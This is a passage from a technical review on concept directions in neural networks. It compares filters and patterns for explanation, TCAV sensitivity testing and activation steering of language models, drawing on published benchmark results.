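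Both methods split a neuron's input x into a distractor and a signal, the part that contributes to the neuron's output. Multiplying the signal by the neuron's weights, entry by entry, gives the contribution of each input. These contributions depend on how one estimates the signal.

In the heartbeat example, suppose the signal is 1 and the heartbeat is 10, so the two channels read 11 and 10. The filter (1, −1) subtracts the second reading from the first, which gives the correct output of 1.

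| Assumption about the signal | Estimated signal | Contributions to the output |
|---|---|---|
| It is the whole input | (11, 10) | 11 and −10 |
| It lies along the filter | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| It lies along the pattern | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 |

The contributions add up to 1 in every row. The first row describes the detector's arithmetic exactly, but its largest contributions come from a heartbeat that cancels out. Layer-wise relevance propagation is a common way to make heat maps of an image. According to Kindermans and colleagues, a basic form of it makes the same assumption as the first row, and its maps are noisy because the distractors are not cancelled. The second row divides the credit equally between a channel that contains the signal and one that doesn't, so only the third row recovers the signal.

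Most neurons in the networks they studied are not purely linear. They pass their score on if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Their weights therefore only need to cancel the distractors present when the score is positive, and these may differ from the distractors in other inputs. To allow for this, Kindermans and colleagues compute separate patterns for positive and negative scores. With y = wᵀx as the score and E₊ as the average over inputs with a positive score, the first of these is

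a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x] E[y]) / (wᵀE₊[xy] − wᵀE₊[x] E[y])

PatternNet then works backwards through the network as in an ordinary gradient calculation, but replaces each neuron's weights with a₊. PatternAttribution replaces them with the entry-by-entry product of w and a₊, so it needs both the filter and the pattern.

In the first test, Kindermans and colleagues subtracted the estimated signal from the input and trained a linear model to predict the neuron's output from the remainder, the supposed distractor. If the estimate is good, the remainder contains nothing that helps predict the output. In VGG-16's convolutional layers, the ordinary pattern and the two-part version did about equally well in all but one layer, and both did far better than the weights. In the final, densely connected layers, the two-part version was best. However, both kinds of pattern were derived by optimising this same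 criterion, which partly explains their success. The test mainly shows that the patterns still work on new images.

Their second test does not favour patterns in this way. They divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the patches by their total contribution according to each method, and replaced them one by one with their average colour. If the ranking is good, the network's confidence in its original prediction should fall quickly. The two-part pattern did best by a large margin, but the ordinary pattern did worse than the filter and beat only a random order.

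This is a clear exception to the rule that patterns are for explanation, possibly because the test measures what the network's output depends on and so can give a high score to a map that highlights suppressors. That can't be the whole reason, since the two-part pattern also removes distractors and did best. A single average over all inputs seems to describe neurons poorly when they are inactive much of the time.

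Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf found a more serious problem with PatternAttribution in 2020. Its heat maps, like those of several related methods, depended little on the parameters in a network's later layers. These layers help determine which class the network predicts, so a map that barely reflects them can't fully explain the prediction. Even when the patterns for single neurons are good, multiplying them through many layers may not produce a faithful explanation.

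### Learned dictionaries contain both vectors

So far, someone has had to choose the concept or the neuron in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns a whole dictionary of directions from unlabeled activations, and each entry comes with both a reading and a writing vector:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f lists how strongly each feature is present, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of f at zero. The rows of W_enc are the filters, and the columns of W_dec are the patterns.

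If the feature values are held fixed, the decoder with the smallest squared error consists of the coefficients from regressing the activations on all the features together. With a single feature, this gives the usual pattern formula, Cov(x, f) / Var(f), and with several it gives the covariate-adjusted pattern described earlier. In practice, training penalties and limits on the columns' length make the decoder match these patterns only approximately.

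Some autoencoders force each feature's reading and writing vectors to be the same. This works well only if the features are nearly at right angles. In the earlier case of two concepts 45° apart, reading concept 1 along its writing direction gives a score of 0.71 when only concept 2 is present. A high enough threshold could prevent this false alarm, but the score would still be wrong when both concepts are present.

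Fel and colleagues list decoder vectors among the common ways to estimate a concept direction, alongside classifiers and mean differences. Someone still has to work out which human concept, if any, a decoder vector corresponds to, and the dictionary may have split the concept of interest across several features.

### Learning encoding–decoding pairs

Autoencoders learn their two vectors by reconstructing activations. Doumanoglou and colleagues instead learn pairs of directions by grouping activations and using the network's own predictions. Their method works on the activations of image patches and needs no concept labels. It trains many linear detectors at once, with penalties that encourage assigning each patch to only a few of them. Each detector's weights are its decoding direction.

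The encoding direction comes from the covariance formula, but with one change. It uses only the patches that the detector accepts:

ŝ = Cov₊(x, wᵀx) / Var₊(wᵀx)

This change addresses a problem with concepts that exclude each other. A patch that shows a car usually doesn't show a tree, so a pattern for "car" computed from all patches points partly away from "tree". The researchers assume that among patches that show a car, the strength of "car" doesn't depend on the strength of "tree", which would remove the bias.

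They tested this on synthetic data in which each patch contained one of three equally common concepts. They drew a concept's strength at random from between 2.75 and 5 if the patch contained it, and from between 0 and 2.25 if it didn't. For these numbers, the formula over all patches gives

v₁ − 0.4 v₂ − 0.4 v₃

while the formula over patches with concept 1 gives v₁ alone. In the experiment, the restricted formula indeed recovered the true directions, and the unrestricted one was less reliable.

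That test supplied the true strengths, but when a detector has to estimate them, the result also depends on the filter. For example, if the two groups have equal covariance and the filter is the Fisher discriminant, restricting the formula to accepted patches returns the mean difference, including any confounds. Doumanoglou and colleagues reduce this problem with a penalty that pushes each filter towards a right angle to the other concepts' encoding directions. On the synthetic data, the full method found all three concepts without labels and measured their strengths with a typical error of 0.06. Without the penalty, the error was 0.31 and the encoding directions were less accurate.

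Training is also designed to find directions that the network uses to make its predictions. The method moves each activation to a point where every detector is at its decision threshold, then favours directions that leave the network's prediction as uncertain as possible at that point. One version moves activations by the shortest route, and another moves them only along the encoding directions.

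Real networks have no known true direction, so the researchers looked at how activations move when a concept gets stronger. They started with an image that contained the concept and repeatedly changed its pixels to raise the detector's score. The activations don't have to move along the filter, because the earlier layers limit how they can change. The researchers fitted a line to this movement and compared it with the encoding direction. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the encoding directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the fitted line. The match was visibly worse when they computed the encoding directions from all patches. This is good evidence that the two vectors in a pair belong together, but not that the pair represents the concept its label names.

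The researchers named the detectors afterwards by comparing them with labelled images. On ResNet18 with 448 directions, the detectors had an average precision of 0.82 to 0.83, meaning about four-fifths of the patches they accepted contained the named concept. Precision was 0.67 for non-negative matrix factorisation and 0.25 for principal component analysis, two standard ways to find directions without labels. On VGG16, matrix factorisation did about as well as the new method. The new detectors' main weakness was that they missed most of the patches containing their concept. With 512 directions on ResNet18, they found only 20% of these patches, while classifiers trained on labels found 60%. Precision was similar, at 0.81 for the new detectors and 0.84 for the trained classifiers.

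The researchers also report that their encoding directions influence ResNet18's predictions more than patterns computed from labels do, but the evidence for this is weak. They counted a pattern as more influential only if it had more influence than every learned direction with the same label, and ties counted against it. Patterns met this standard in 34% of comparisons, but where two learned directions share a label, a pattern that was typically just as influential would meet it only about a third of the time.

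The clearest benefit of having both vectors is in explaining single predictions. For networks that average over all patches before a final linear layer, Doumanoglou and colleagues calculate how much concept i in one patch contributes to a class score:

contribution = (uᵀŝᵢ) × (amount of concept i in the patch − amount in a baseline)

Here u is the network's weight vector for the class. The first factor uses the encoding direction to show how the concept affects the class, and the second uses the decoding directions to measure how much of the concept is present. The baseline is a point where the network's output favors no class.

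In one example, ResNet18 correctly identified a photograph of a baseball field. The largest positive contributions came from the concepts labelled "batter's box" and "baseball stadium", and from the absence of "train" and "forest road". The contributions accounted for all but 0.28 of the class score of 19.7. But this total includes a correction for directions that training had not fully settled, and the correction reversed the sign of the contribution for several concepts, including "sky" and "wall".

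## Testing whether a model's output depends on a concept

An accurate detector doesn't show that the rest of the network uses the concept. A skin-lesion classifier might represent a band-aid in its middle layers without that representation affecting its melanoma prediction. One way to test for use is to move the activation slightly in the concept's direction and see whether the output changes. Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs for this purpose in their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV).

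### How TCAV works

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. The classifier computes a number for each class, called a logit, which is higher the more strongly it favours that class. Let h(x) be the zebra logit as a function of the activation x at the chosen layer. The analyst then takes four steps:

1. Compute a direction v for stripes from striped photographs and random ones.
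2. For each zebra photograph, compute the gradient ∇h(x), which lists how fast the logit rises as each coordinate of the activation increases.
3. Take the dot product of the gradient and the direction, S(x) = ∇h(x)ᵀv. This is the concept sensitivity.
4. Count the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. This share is the TCAV score.

A score near 1 means a small step towards stripes raises the zebra logit for almost every zebra photograph, and a score near 0 means it almost never does. Analysts usually read 0.5 as no consistent effect. Kim and colleagues note that the score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, and that another measure could use the size of the sensitivities.

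### Why the gradient needs a pattern

Imagine that the amount of a concept, c, could vary smoothly in an input, so that the activation becomes x(c). By the chain rule,

dh/dc = ∇h(x)ᵀ (dx/dc)

The last factor is the change in the activation as the concept changes, which a pattern describes. The gradient already weights each coordinate of the activation by its effect on the logit. If v is a filter, its dot product with the gradient measures how similar the two sets of weights are, and it can be far from zero even if the concept has no effect on the logit.

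The pattern is also the better choice because its product with the gradient stays the same when the units or other coordinates change, since the gradient transforms like a filter. The gradient's product with a filter generally depends on the coordinates, and rescaling one of them can even reverse its sign.

When the pattern a keeps its original length, the sensitivity ∇hᵀa estimates how much the logit would change if the activation moved by the average difference between examples with and without the concept. The length of a classifier's weight vector does not represent this difference.

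### A network that ignores the concept

Suppose the rest of the network computes the logit x₁ − x₂, so its weights are (1, −1), and the concept moves activations along (1, 1). Adding the concept raises both coordinates equally and leaves the logit unchanged, so the true sensitivity is zero. If the noise in the two coordinates is uncorrelated, the Fisher discriminant filter is (1, 1) with each entry divided by that coordinate's noise variance. The table shows the filter scaled to length 1.

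| Within-class variances | Filter | Filter's sensitivity | Filter's TCAV score | Exact pattern's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 0.1 | (0.09, 1.00) | −0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 1.1 | (1.00, 0.09) | +0.91 | 1 | 0 |

The two rows have the same network and concept and differ only in the noise. The filter puts most of its weight on the coordinate with less noise, so an analyst using it would conclude that the concept counts against the class in one dataset and in favour of it in the other.

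The pattern also has a problem here, because the score counts only the signs of the sensitivities. A linear network has the same gradient for every input, so the score can only be 0 or 1, as Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-TCAV*. An estimated pattern of (1.02, 0.98), scaled to unit length, has a sensitivity of only 0.03 but a score of 1. A sensitivity of exactly zero gives a score of 0 rather than 0.5, because zero is not positive. The score is also limited to 0 or 1 at the last hidden layer of many classifiers, where only a linear layer remains.

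More data improves the estimated sensitivity but not the score. In this example, the standard error of the sensitivity along the estimated pattern falls from about 0.15 with 50 examples per group to 0.05 with 500. The estimate gets closer to zero but is still positive half the time. An analyst who reports its size and standard error can see that it is compatible with no effect.

### Rotating distractors and synthetic birds

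Pahde and colleagues tested the same kind of model, a linear one with weights (1, −1) that separates two classes. Some points in one class contain a concept along (1, 1), and the researchers fitted CAVs to tell these points from the others in that class. As they rotated a distractor through 180 degrees, the pattern's sensitivity stayed at zero, while the filter's depended on the angle. They plotted the sensitivity itself, which avoids the problem with counting signs.

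For the Fisher discriminant, the filter's sensitivity before scaling is proportional to sin 2τ, where τ is the angle between the distractor and the concept. The sensitivity is zero when the two are parallel or perpendicular, and largest in magnitude, with opposite signs, at 45° and 135°. This explains the result in the table, whose two rows correspond to 45° and 135°.

For their test on real networks, Pahde and colleagues used the FunnyBirds images again, because an accurate network has to use the one part that defines each class. For each of the ten classes, they computed the TCAV score for that part at the last convolutional layer of three networks and measured how far the score was from 0.5. This distance can be at most 0.5.

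The pattern reached the maximum in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, but the filters from four kinds of linear model did not. Maps of the sensitivity across the image suggest that noise was the reason. For a wing concept in VGG16, negative contributions from noise outweighed the positive ones and gave the filter's total the wrong sign.

In ResNet18, every method reached the maximum score, although the maps located the concepts poorly. The network's structure may explain the scores, since only average pooling and one linear layer follow its final convolutional block. If the activations came from the end of that block, every score had to be 0 or 1, and even a random direction would have received a perfect score.

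The FunnyBirds measure also ignores the sign of the effect, so a score of 0, which would mean that the defining part counts against its own class, is as good as a score of 1. The test includes no concept that the network ignores, so a method that found every concept important would do well. The results show that filters can miss a concept the network uses, but only the two-dimensional experiment provides evidence that patterns avoid false alarms.

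### Significance and repeated fits

Even a random set of images produces a CAV, so Kim and colleagues recommend a significance test. They refit the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random examples each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) replace the 0.5 baseline with one taken from CAVs trained on random images.

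Passing such a test doesn't show that the result is correct. The filter in the worked example would pass easily, because nearly every fit gives the same wrong sign.

A pattern can also pass the test by mistake if every run uses the same concept examples, because all the runs then share the sampling error in the average of those examples. Suppose each group has 50 examples and a linear network's output doesn't depend on the concept. The long-run share of positive scores is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so a test with 500 runs would give a significant result about nine times in ten. Drawing new concept examples for each run avoids this, as does including the sampling error of both groups in the standard error of the sensitivity.

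Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance of the CAV and of each sensitivity falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, but the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling as N grows. They attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero, since a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sensitivity's sign. They recommend using the mean difference with as many random examples as possible to get a stable direction, but dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the results to get a stable score.

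*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) disputes the advice to divide the data. Smaller samples make each CAV noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. For example, if the true sensitivity is two standard errors above zero when one CAV uses all the data, that CAV gives the right sign 98% of the time. If the data is split five ways, each CAV gives the right sign only 81% of the time, so the expected average score is 0.81.

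Their alternative fits one CAV to all the data and replaces each input's yes-or-no vote with

Φ(S(x) / τ(x))

where τ(x) is the standard error of that input's sensitivity and Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. An input with a sensitivity near zero contributes about half a vote. Under their Gaussian model, with no prior preference for either sign, the formula gives the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. Dividing S(x) / τ(x) by √(s − 1) gives the same expected score as averaging s runs, with no larger variance. In tests on bird photographs, this version closely matched the average of five runs and varied less.

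Both papers attribute the problem to the same hard cutoff at zero, and the smooth score makes better use of a fixed set of examples if the standard errors are accurate. But it still measures confidence in the sign of the sensitivity, so even a negligible sensitivity gets a score near 1 if it is estimated precisely enough. Its size therefore needs to be reported as well.

The choice of direction also affects repeatability. Aslam and colleagues compared patterns with support vector machines on four architectures and five datasets, and found that patterns gave scores that varied less and were more often statistically significant.

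### Testing a mixture of concepts

If a second concept is more common in the concept examples, the pattern is v₁ + b v₂, as in the earlier discussion of confounds. The sensitivity is then

∇hᵀa = ∇hᵀv₁ + b ∇hᵀv₂

A concept that the network does not use therefore gets b times the sensitivity of the one it uses. Counting only the signs of the sensitivities makes this worse, because even a small b can produce a score of 1.

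Nicolson and colleagues showed the problem with classifier CAVs on synthetic images of coloured shapes. One of their classes was "striped triangles", which depends on texture and shape but not on colour. When every combination of properties was equally common, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. When triangles were the only red shapes, "red" also had a high score. The network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably did not rely on red. It could still have used red as an extra clue, because every red shape in those images was a triangle.

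At a layer followed only by linear operations, the pattern test is even less informative than it looks. If the weights of that final part are u, then

uᵀa = uᵀμ₁ − uᵀμ₀

This is the average logit of the examples with the concept minus the average logit of those without it. An analyst could compute this difference from the network's outputs for the two groups, without gradients. The difference will be positive for any concept that tends to appear in photographs the network labels as zebras, such as grass, whether or not the network uses the concept.

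Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, including Pahde, looked for false alarms of this kind in *ICON decomposition* (2026). They trained VGG16 on skin photographs, some of which contained an artificial microscope lens but none an artificial timestamp. They then computed scores for "timestamp" on test sets where its correlation with the lens ranged from 0.32 to 0.95. To compare methods, they took each TCAV score's distance from 0.5 and divided it by the sum of these distances for 18 concepts and classes. The timestamp's share was about 9% with patterns and ranged from 0.5% to 11% with classifier CAVs. An equal share would be 5.6%.

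Rane and colleagues treat the correct value as zero because the training data contained no timestamps. This rules out a learned shortcut, but an unfamiliar mark can still affect a network's output. They also tested the last two layers, where counting signs tends to push scores towards 0 or 1 whatever the size of the sensitivity. The false alarms may therefore come partly from the score, not only from the direction.

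Their own method, ICON, gave the timestamp less than 1%. It divides a layer's variance among all the labeled concepts and the outcome, and assigns any shared variance to the strongest contributor. This reduces false alarms but could also hide a weaker concept that the network uses.

A smoother score can still be confounded. For the bird photographs, Schnoor and colleagues computed one mean difference from all the examples and another by averaging the differences within each species. The two could give considerably different shares of positive sensitivities because some attributes are more common in some species than in others.

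The choice of examples without the concept also affects the score. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) calls this choice "rather arbitrary" and considers how an attacker could exploit it to push a score towards 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues vary it deliberately in their relative CAVs, which might compare stripes with dots and meshes instead of random images. A score for stripes is therefore relative to the comparison examples, which should be reported with it.

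### Layers, gradients and interventions

A concept's score can differ between layers. In the synthetic images, Nicolson and colleagues found that "cross" had a positive influence on one class at one layer and a negative influence at another, although classifiers detected the shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. The layers in between are nonlinear, so adding a fixed vector at one layer generally isn't equivalent to adding a fixed vector at a later one. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers.

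Aslam and colleagues propose a shortcut that uses patterns and tests only the last hidden layer. They measure the agreement between two layers as 1 minus the difference between their scores, averaged over concepts. This agreement was mostly above 0.75 for the four layers before the last hidden one. However, two layers that gave scores of 0 or 1 at random would average an agreement of 0.5. The shortcut also relies on the layer where the pattern test reduces to comparing average outputs.

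Even with the right direction at the right layer, a gradient measures only the effect of a very small change. Suppose the zebra logit is min(s, 1), where s is the amount of stripes, so it rises with s and levels off at 1. If every zebra photograph has s = 2, all the sensitivities are zero and so is the TCAV score, yet removing the stripes completely would lower the logit from 1 to 0.

Subtracting the whole pattern from the activation and running the rest of the network would reveal this effect. But the shifted activation may be unlike any that a real image produces, and a confounded pattern would still change several concepts at once. If the concept can be edited in the input, it is safer to edit it there and measure the change in the logit. For a timestamp, this means running the network on the same photographs with and without it, which doesn't require a concept direction.

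## Steering a model along a concept direction

Steering takes a larger step along a concept direction than a sensitivity test does, in order to change what the model does. The most common way to steer a language model is to add a fixed vector to the activations at one layer while the model runs:

x′ = x + αv

Steering adds αv to the model's activations, where v is the concept direction and α sets the strength. This leaves the model's weights unchanged and takes almost no computing time. If v is the mean difference, without rescaling, and α is 1, the addition moves the average activation without the concept onto the average activation with it. Stronger steering usually changes the model's behaviour more, until the text becomes incoherent.

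Researchers steer with both patterns and filters. *Selective Steering* (2026) calls the mean difference the most established choice. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses it alongside the weights of a logistic classifier, computing each from 50 examples with the concept and 50 without. Anyone who already monitors a model for the concept can conveniently reuse the detector's weights, but weights that detect the concept well can be ineffective for steering.

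### Why a good detector can steer badly

Adding a small step αv to a layer's activations changes the output by about α times the concept sensitivity gᵀv, where g is the output's gradient with respect to those activations. This gradient depends on the layers after the intervention, whereas a detector's accuracy depends only on the activations it reads. A concept can therefore be easy to detect at a layer where steering along its direction has little effect on the output.

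In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Sadeghi and Becker found that steering can differ greatly between layers with similar detection accuracy. At each of ten layers, they scaled the mean difference for truthfulness to a tenth of the activation's length and added it to the activation. They measured how much the log-probability of the true answer rose relative to that of the most likely false one. The gain was 0.46 at layer 10 and 0.01 at layer 28, although the best detectors at those layers had AUROCs of 0.946 and 0.937. For sentiment, steering was much stronger at layer 28 than at layer 10.

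Filters can also work poorly for steering because the covariance correction tilts them toward axes along which activations barely vary. A long step along such an axis produces activations unlike those of any ordinary input, which may have little effect on later layers or unpredictable effects.

In the two-channel Gaussian example, the pattern is (1, 0) and the filter is (1, 2). If later layers use only channel 1, a step of length 1 changes their output by 1 along the pattern and by 0.45 along the filter, because most of the filter's step goes into channel 2. If later layers instead compute x₁ + 2x₂, the best possible reading of the concept, the same step changes their output by 1 along the pattern and by 2.24 along the filter.

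This advantage disappears if steps are measured by their Mahalanobis length, √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), which expresses a step in within-class standard deviations of the activations and accounts for their correlations. The filter's step has a length of 4.15 and the pattern's has a length of 1.54.

| Output of later layers | Pattern, effect per unit of length | Filter, effect per unit of length | Pattern, effect per unit of Mahalanobis length | Filter, effect per unit of Mahalanobis length |
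|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| x₁ + 2x₂ | 1.00 | 2.24 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

If later layers read the concept with the Fisher discriminant w = Σ⁻¹a, where a is the pattern (the mean difference), then steering along a has the largest effect on that readout per unit of Mahalanobis length. For a direction v, this effect is wᵀv / √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), which is largest when v is proportional to Σw = a, by the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument that shows the filter is the best detector.

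### Equal side effects

The ranking of two steering vectors thus depends on how one measures the size of the push. Almost any direction will look effective if the push is strong enough, but a strong push also disturbs behaviour unrelated to the concept. A fair comparison scales the vectors so that they disturb unrelated behaviour equally.

Sadeghi and Becker measure the disturbance on neutral text. They run the model on 200 sentences from Wikipedia with and without steering, and compare its probabilities for the next token:

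K = average over sentences of Σ p₀ log(p₀ / p₁)

Here p₀ is a token's probability without steering, p₁ is its probability with steering, and the sum runs over all tokens. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if steering leaves the predictions unchanged.

For small steps, K is about ½α² vᵀFv, where the matrix F describes how strongly the predictions on neutral text respond to each direction. With K fixed, the effect on the target behaviour is therefore proportional to

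gᵀv / √(vᵀFv)

This has the same form as the separation of a detector and is largest when v is proportional to F⁻¹g. Both g and F depend on the later layers, and neither appears in the formula for the mean difference, a. The mean difference is therefore the best steering vector only if Fa is proportional to g.

### Earlier comparisons

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) made the first direct comparison in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They steered LLaMA-7B towards truthful answers by shifting the outputs of 48 attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They chose the heads in which a linear classifier best separated true from false answers, and tried several directions within them. Their main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model can't do well by declining every question.

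| Direction | Truthful × informative | Divergence K |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random direction | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Classifier weights | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 42.3% | 0.27 |

Steering along the mean difference improved the score by 11.8 points, compared with 4.3 for the classifier weights, but it also changed the model's other predictions much more. If the gain grows with the square root of this side effect, the mean difference's gain would be about 30% larger at equal side effect, rather than nearly three times as large. However, Li and colleagues chose the best strength for each direction separately and report that the mean difference tolerated stronger steering, so steering harder along the classifier weights would probably not have closed the gap.

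Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested whether steering could make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. They computed directions from simple statements, such as ones about which country a city is in, and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean. An effect of 0 means steering did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labeled false statements as true as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse. The table averages their results over four training sets.

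| Model and change | Logistic regression | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, false to true | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, true to false | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, false to true | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, true to false | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The mean difference did better at steering in 14 of the 16 comparisons, although both kinds of direction were about equally accurate as detectors on the test statements. Its advantage was large in the smaller model but slight or absent in the larger one.

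Part of this lead may come from how Marks and Tegmark set the strength. They scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement brings that statement's score on the vector's own detector to that of the average true statement. The length of a classifier's vector is then the length of the mean difference multiplied by the cosine between the two. At a cosine of 0.3, typical of the language-model classifiers described at the start, the classifier's vector is 0.3 times as long as the mean difference, and its component along the mean difference is 0.09 times as long. Bajwa and Poesio, whose ranking of steering vectors varied between behaviours, used the same scaling.

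A control in the same study shows that successful steering doesn't prove that a vector represents the intended concept. Marks and Tegmark computed a vector from the mean difference between likely and unlikely text, without using truth labels. In the 13B model, this vector shifted the model toward treating false statements as true, with an effect of 0.70. They suggest this worked because likely statements in the test set were nearly always true.

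*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to prefer the mean difference. If every pair of examples differs by the same vector, averaging the differences recovers that vector exactly, whereas a classifier may only approximate its direction. The argument is sound, but it assumes most of its conclusion by assuming that every pair differs by the same vector.

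*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on a common benchmark. According to Sadeghi and Becker's summary, classifier weights and the mean difference can detect a concept equally well but have different effects when used for steering. Simple baselines, including the mean difference, also steered better than sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen partly dispute the finding about autoencoders in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). When they used labelled examples to select and name the features, autoencoders came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights.

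### Between the filter and the mean difference

These studies all compare two fixed directions. Sadeghi and Becker instead vary the direction gradually, using the ridge family introduced earlier, in which a small λ gives a filter and a very large λ gives the mean difference. They tested 13 values of λ from 0.001τ to 1000τ, where τ is the average within-class variance, and added the mean difference itself as the end point.

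The models were LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and the main tests used one layer a little before the middle of each. For truthfulness, the detection data were TruthfulQA questions followed by true or false answers. The steering effect was the change in the gap between the log-probabilities of the true answer and the most probable false one. For sentiment, the detection data were positive and negative Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. The steering prompt was the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words.

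Sadeghi and Becker steered at six strengths and interpolated to find each direction's effect at a fixed budget K, which was very small (0.0013 to 0.0028, depending on the model and concept). In the table, each range of λ contains the best value and every tested value within one standard error of it. Effects are multiples of the mean difference's effect. For the last column, the researchers chose λ on one half of the held-out data and used the other half to measure its effect.

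| Concept and model | Best λ for detection | Best λ for steering | Steering effect at λ = τ | Steering effect at the chosen λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 1.56 |
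| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 1.27 |

Detection worked best with λ near τ, while steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, and the best values for the two tasks did not overlap in any of the six cases. For truthfulness, steering along the best detection direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the mean difference, and no other direction clearly beat the mean difference. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference.

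Most of this follows from the rule that only the part of a push along the mean difference changes the behaviour. The directions at the filter end had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, so they would need a push two to four times as large to match its effect. For the same side effect, the push could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large. The rule reproduced the shape of the steering curve in all six cases, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. It underestimated the effect of intermediate directions for sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, so some of the push at right angles to the mean difference also changed the behaviour there.

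Like the older studies, the new results show that the mean difference usually steers better than a filter, and they also show that this holds when side effects are equal. For detection, however, Sadeghi and Becker found the mean difference much worse than a filter, whereas Marks and Tegmark, and Wu and colleagues, found little difference between the two. Marks and Tegmark's statements vary little apart from their truth, so a filter had fewer distractors to cancel. In AxBench, a text's score is its highest token score. When Sadeghi and Becker applied that rule to their own detectors, AUROC fell in all six cases, by up to 0.10, but they had fitted those detectors only to the last token.

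### Matched texts, other layers and other models

The advantage of intermediate directions for sentiment came largely from a mismatch between the detection and steering texts. The detectors used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. The researchers therefore computed the mean difference from activations at the end of one kind of text and added it to activations from another. When they computed the directions from the steering prompts instead, the advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ also became less effective at steering, with 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect.

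This suggests computing a steering vector from the same kind of text, and at the same token position, as the activations it will change. The evidence is confounded by length, because matching the texts also made them shorter.

Matching had a different result for truthfulness in Gemma, where it meant removing an instruction from the steering prompt. This reduced the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19, and the direction at λ = τ then steered 1.3 times as well as the mean difference. The best λ for steering was still larger than the best λ for detection, as in the other five matched cases.

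This order was stable across layers. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths for each model and concept, and the best steering direction lay closer to the mean difference than the best detector did in 59 of 60 combinations. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference had almost no effect. The order also held in all four cases where they could test rotating the activation towards the direction instead of adding the direction to it. The best λ for steering varied more. For example, for truthfulness in Qwen, an intermediate direction was 27% better than the mean difference at layer 12 but only 5% better at layer 16.

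Filters and patterns also transfer differently between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of each pair of models on neutral text. They transferred steering vectors with the map from source to target, and filters with the transpose of the map from target to source. A transferred filter kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target's own filter, while a transferred mean difference had 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own. The filter kept the larger share in 11 of 12 cases, but AUROC and steering effect are on different scales, and nine of the cases were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers set in advance.

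The study covers few models and concepts, and it measures changes in probabilities, not whether the model's answers become more accurate. It measures side effects only on the next token after neutral sentences, so two directions with the same K could still differ in how much they disrupt a long answer. The filters are all regularised discriminants computed from a formula, and trained classifiers could behave differently.

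### When one vector doesn't fit

The effect of steering varies widely between behaviours and between prompts, which averages don't show. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Each vector came from 250 pairs of multiple-choice prompts, one ending with the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the answer that doesn't. Steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of new prompts, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

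Across behaviours, two properties of the training activations were significantly correlated with larger steering effects and with fewer prompts that moved the wrong way. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the mean difference. The second is how well the two groups of activations separate along the mean difference.

For the most steerable behaviours, the difference within a typical pair was about twice as long as the mean difference. For the least steerable, it was more than four times as long, because differences in conflicting directions cancel when averaged. If all the differences have similar lengths, their average cosine with the mean difference is about 0.5 in the first case and less than 0.25 in the second. Im and Li's assumption of a constant shift is therefore far from true even for the most steerable behaviours.

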